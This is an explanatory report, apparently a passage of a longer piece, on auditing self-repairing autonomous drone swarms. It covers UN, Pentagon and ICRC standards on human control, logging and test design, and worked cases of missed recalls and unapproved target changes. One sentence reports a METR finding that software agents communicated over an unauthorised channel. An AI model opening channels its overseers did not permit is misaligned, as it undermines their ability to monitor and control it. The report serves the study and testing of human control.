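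This could put the same swarm in different categories under the UN text and the Pentagon's definitions. Just Security describes drones from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although their operators still approve each attack. They are semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions when used that way, but might count as autonomous if judged by capability. Similarly, a swarm that can choose a substitute target may fall under the UN text even on a flight where it only re-routes messages.

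The agreed elements include human judgement and control, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays the same Washington Post article as RTVI, reports that a requirement for a person to check AI-selected targets before a strike was also removed.

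Losing traceability is a problem in self-repair because an investigator has to follow a task from the lost drone to its replacement. The loss of the target check also matters, since the situation may have changed by the time the replacement arrives.

Turkey stated on record that it read the human-control provisions as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised, including navigation and self-protection. Re-routing and reconnecting would easily fit that reading, and reassigning a search probably would too. But this is one country's interpretation, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes.

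The treaty's Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026, after agreeing to develop an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a binding text.

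The conference therefore created no new rules for swarms. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law still applies. Whichever drone carries out an attack, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships.

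The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that a civilian bus can become a military target while it carries soldiers, then go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change its status. When one drone replaces another, more time passes between approval and attack, which increases the risk of hitting a bus that has become civilian again.

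These standards for weapons don't cover a search by unarmed drones, although aviation and radio rules may. The table shows how the weapons standards apply to an armed swarm.

| Standard | Legal force | Re-routing or reconnecting | Taking over an approved attack | Choosing a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy, under revision | Does not change the weapon's category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
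| Review of new weapons | Binding on parties to the protocol | Relevant if it affects attacks | Covered | Covered |
| UN experts' text | Not binding | Allowed within authorised limits, on Turkey's reading | Depends on what the system can do | Falls within the characterisation |
| ICRC's proposed limits | Recommendation | Relevant if it makes effects unpredictable | Only against military objectives by nature | Only against military objectives by nature |

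### Six questions to ask

No government or standards body has adopted the procedure below. It combines the American question of who selected the target with the UN experts' requirement that people understand a weapon's effects. It also draws on ideas from earlier sections, including Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's distinction between command and control and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tests of human control. The procedure can also be used for unarmed swarms.

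1. What had the operator ordered and permitted when the loss happened?
2. What did the repair change: a path, a position, who does a task, the task itself, its object, or the limits?
3. Had anyone stated the range of outcomes and tested it?
4. Did the operator find out in time?
5. Could the operator have stopped or undone the repair?
6. Did the swarm use only permitted links and means?

To answer the first question, an investigator should write down the task, the boundaries, the time limit and the permitted repairs before looking at what the drones did, because people tend to reconstruct an order to fit what happened. If the order was to photograph S1 and S2, nobody should later describe it as an order to find the walker by any means.

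One repair can change several things. When E and F flew back to restore contact, they changed the network's paths and their own positions, and they left part of the search undone. The investigator should list every change and judge the repair by the most serious one. A repair that changes the task, its object or the limits changes what the operator commanded, so it fails unless the operator had permitted that change. The remaining questions help explain how the change happened.

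A range of outcomes should be specific enough for a test to prove it wrong. "The swarm adapts to losses" is too vague. A tester can check a statement such as "If any one drone fails, another covers its strip within ten minutes, no drone leaves the valley, and two drones may cover the same strip while the network is split."

"In time" means before the operator's last chance to change the outcome. Suppose the surviving drones detect a loss after 6 seconds, choose a replacement at 7 seconds and notify the operator at 8. The replacement is 300 m from the target and flies at 15 metres per second, so it strikes 27 seconds after the loss. If a stop command takes a second to arrive, the operator has 18 seconds to understand the message and send the command. In a search, a notice that arrives minutes later could still be in time.

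An operator who could not stop a repair may have accepted that in advance, for example by sending a robot into a tunnel. The investigator should then ask how long the operator was unable to intervene, what the swarm could do in that time, and whether anyone could reverse the swarm's actions. A strike is irreversible, unlike a search of the wrong strip, where the drone can turn back.

A repair that otherwise went well can still fail the last question. Suppose a commander has told the drones to stay off a town's mobile network because the enemy could use it to locate them. If a drone loses its mesh link and connects to a phone mast, it has regained contact by breaking an order, whereas restoring the mesh link would have been permitted. Software agents also opened a forbidden link in July 2026, when they communicated over a channel nobody had authorised, according to an August report by METR,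 a group that evaluates AI systems.

### The records and the tests that produce them

| Question | Records | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What had the operator ordered and permitted? | Numbered orders, permissions and expiry times, software version, settings | Read the settings back from every drone before take-off |
| What changed? | Routing tables, positions, task lists and bids before and after, images of any target | Stage a loss without warning the operator |
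| What was the range? | Written predictions, results of every run | Repeat each loss, and force a partition |
| Did the operator find out in time? | Times of the loss, its detection, the repair and the operator's alert | Stage a loss while the operator is busy |
| Could the operator stop it? | Commands sent, received and obeyed, for each drone | Send a recall during a split |
| Which links and means did the swarm use? | Message logs, radio logs, list of permitted links | Block a permitted link and record all transmissions with a separate receiver |

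Someone has to plan for these records before the flight. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials from three of them did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, but a team that leaves monitoring until later may find that its drones don't store what an investigator needs.

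The log may be lost when a drone crashes, so each drone should regularly copy its latest orders and bids to a neighbour. The survivors' logs will still disagree in places. After a split, each group has its own record, and the investigator needs both to find out whether two drones claimed the same strip.

Testers should also compare all the clocks before and after each flight, because a clock error can change the apparent order of events. Suppose the station's log shows a recall at 14:03:08, and C's log shows it taking over a task at 14:03:10. C appears to have started a new task after the recall. But if C's clock is three seconds ahead of the station's, C started at 14:03:07, before the operator sent the recall.

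With good logs, an investigator can replay an auction. If the recorded bids for S1 are 8 from C, 6 from E and 2 from F, the software should choose C again. If it chooses E, either the records are incomplete or the drones were running different software. An investigator can also replay a learned method if someone kept the exact version of the model and its input data. The replay will show whether the model produces the same answer, but not necessarily why.

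A staged loss should sometimes switch off a drone's radio while it keeps flying. In the valley, switching off D's radio splits the network and leaves D searching a strip that another drone may take over. A tester can then see how the swarm handles the split and whether two drones end up doing the same task. If the tester recalls the swarm at that moment, the same flight also measures how long E and F continue without the order. (D needs a separate way to bring it home, such as a timer.)

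Repeating every test takes a lot of flying time. The swarm can lose any one of its six drones, or any of 15 pairs, which makes 21 different losses. To be 95% confident of 95% reliability, a tester needs 59 successes in a row for each loss, or 1,239 flights in total. At 20 minutes a flight, that is 413 hours.

The network diagram shows that 12 of the 21 losses cut at least one survivor off from the station before any drone moves to repair the network. Losing B alone does not, but losing B and C together cuts off D, E and F. Testers can fly the most likely and most harmful of the 12 and try the rest in simulation, as long as they report which results came from flights and which from simulation.

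Repeated flights alone are a poor way to show that a rare but deadly error will not happen. To be 95% confident that a takeover hits the right target at least 999 times in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 consecutive successes, or about 1,000 hours of flying. It's usually better to give each drone a simple limit, such as no attack without a fresh approval, and to test that limit thousands of times on the ground. Flight tests must then show that the limit still works after a loss.

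### Six repairs judged

**A path changes after B is lost.** The operator sent the drones to search the valley and permitted them to relay each other's messages. When D starts sending its pictures through C, only the path changes. The operator can read about the change later in the log, and the swarm can go back to the old path if B's signal returns. This repair passes if C was a permitted relay and the pictures arrived. In an armed swarm, the tester should also send a stop command along the new path and time it, because the longer path may delay the command by more than the operator can accept.

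**C takes over strip S1.** This repair changes who does the task, but not the strip or the purpose. The operator permitted reassignment inside the valley and can send C back. This repair passes too, provided the operator had accepted how it would set back the search of C's own area. If C left a more likely place unsearched in order to cover S1, the scoring formula is at fault, and the bid log is the best place to find the error.

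**C and F both take S1 while the network is split.** If the stated range included double searches during a split, the repair is acceptable for a search, though inefficient. If the developer promised one drone per strip in all conditions, the promise was false, and deliberately splitting the network would have exposed this. The station could reach C but not F, so the operator could have ended the duplication only by moving C. The same result would be a failure if the task were irreversible.

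**E and F never receive the recall.** The repair passes if they turn back when their 120-second permission runs out, even though their operator wanted them home earlier. E's clock can start six seconds late, so the developer should have stated a limit of 126 seconds. If E is still searching after 200 seconds, the investigator should look for the message that last restarted its clock. If that message came from F, the time limit was not working, and the repair fails even if the extra pictures are useful.

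The operator's screen needs its own verdict, and it fails if it showed E and F returning when neither had acknowledged the recall.

**A survivor takes over an approved strike.** The operator has approved an attack on one tank, the first drone is lost, and a second strikes the same tank. The second drone might carry a larger warhead or approach over a row of houses, which could turn an attack with little risk to civilians into one with a great deal. The investigator therefore needs to know the conditions attached to the approval as well as the target. The repair passes if the permission covered a replacement, the second drone met those conditions, and the operator either had time to stop it or had knowingly accepted that nobody could.

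Now suppose the tank has driven away and the surviving drone chooses another. If the operator approved only the first tank, the repair fails at the second question, because taking over for the lost drone doesn't permit the survivor to change the target. This is true even if the new target is also an enemy tank and nobody else is hurt.

An order to attack a group is harder to judge. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that a scout found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them individually. The formation was specific when the commander chose it, but the drones must now identify which tanks belonged to it. A cautious investigator would accept an attack on a tank that the drones had tracked continuously since the approval. Attacking a tank because it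 looks like one from the formation is much closer to picking a target from a class, and should need a new approval.

### Where the three positions disagree

People who hold the delegation view, the lost-control view and the case-by-case view can answer all six questions identically and still reach different verdicts.

| Repair | Delegation view | Lost-control view | Case-by-case view |
|---|---|---|---|
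| D sends pictures through C | Acceptable | Acceptable if commands still get through | Acceptable |
| C takes over S1 | Acceptable | Acceptable if the operator can call C back | Acceptable |
| C and F both search S1 | A fault in the plan | A warning about what the rules may produce elsewhere | Harmless in a search, serious in an attack |
| E and F miss the recall | Acceptable until the permission expires | A loss of control for up to two minutes | Depends on what they can do in that time |
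| A survivor strikes the approved tank | Acceptable if the permission covered it | Unacceptable if nobody could stop it | Depends on whether it would have held off for a bus |
| A survivor picks another tank | Unacceptable unless the order allowed a choice | Unacceptable | Unacceptable without a new human decision |

The disagreement is clearest in the missed recall. On the delegation view, the operator's decision to allow 120 seconds still governs E and F, while the lost-control view holds that this decision cannot substitute for the ability to stop them now. Both sides can accept the log, which records that the drones obeyed the rule and that the operator could not reach them.

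A different design may avoid that disagreement, which a better test won't settle. For example, the drones could be allowed to search but not attack while they are out of contact. A commander who rejects that compromise because of jamming has to justify giving up the chance to stop the attack, and should do so in writing before take-off.
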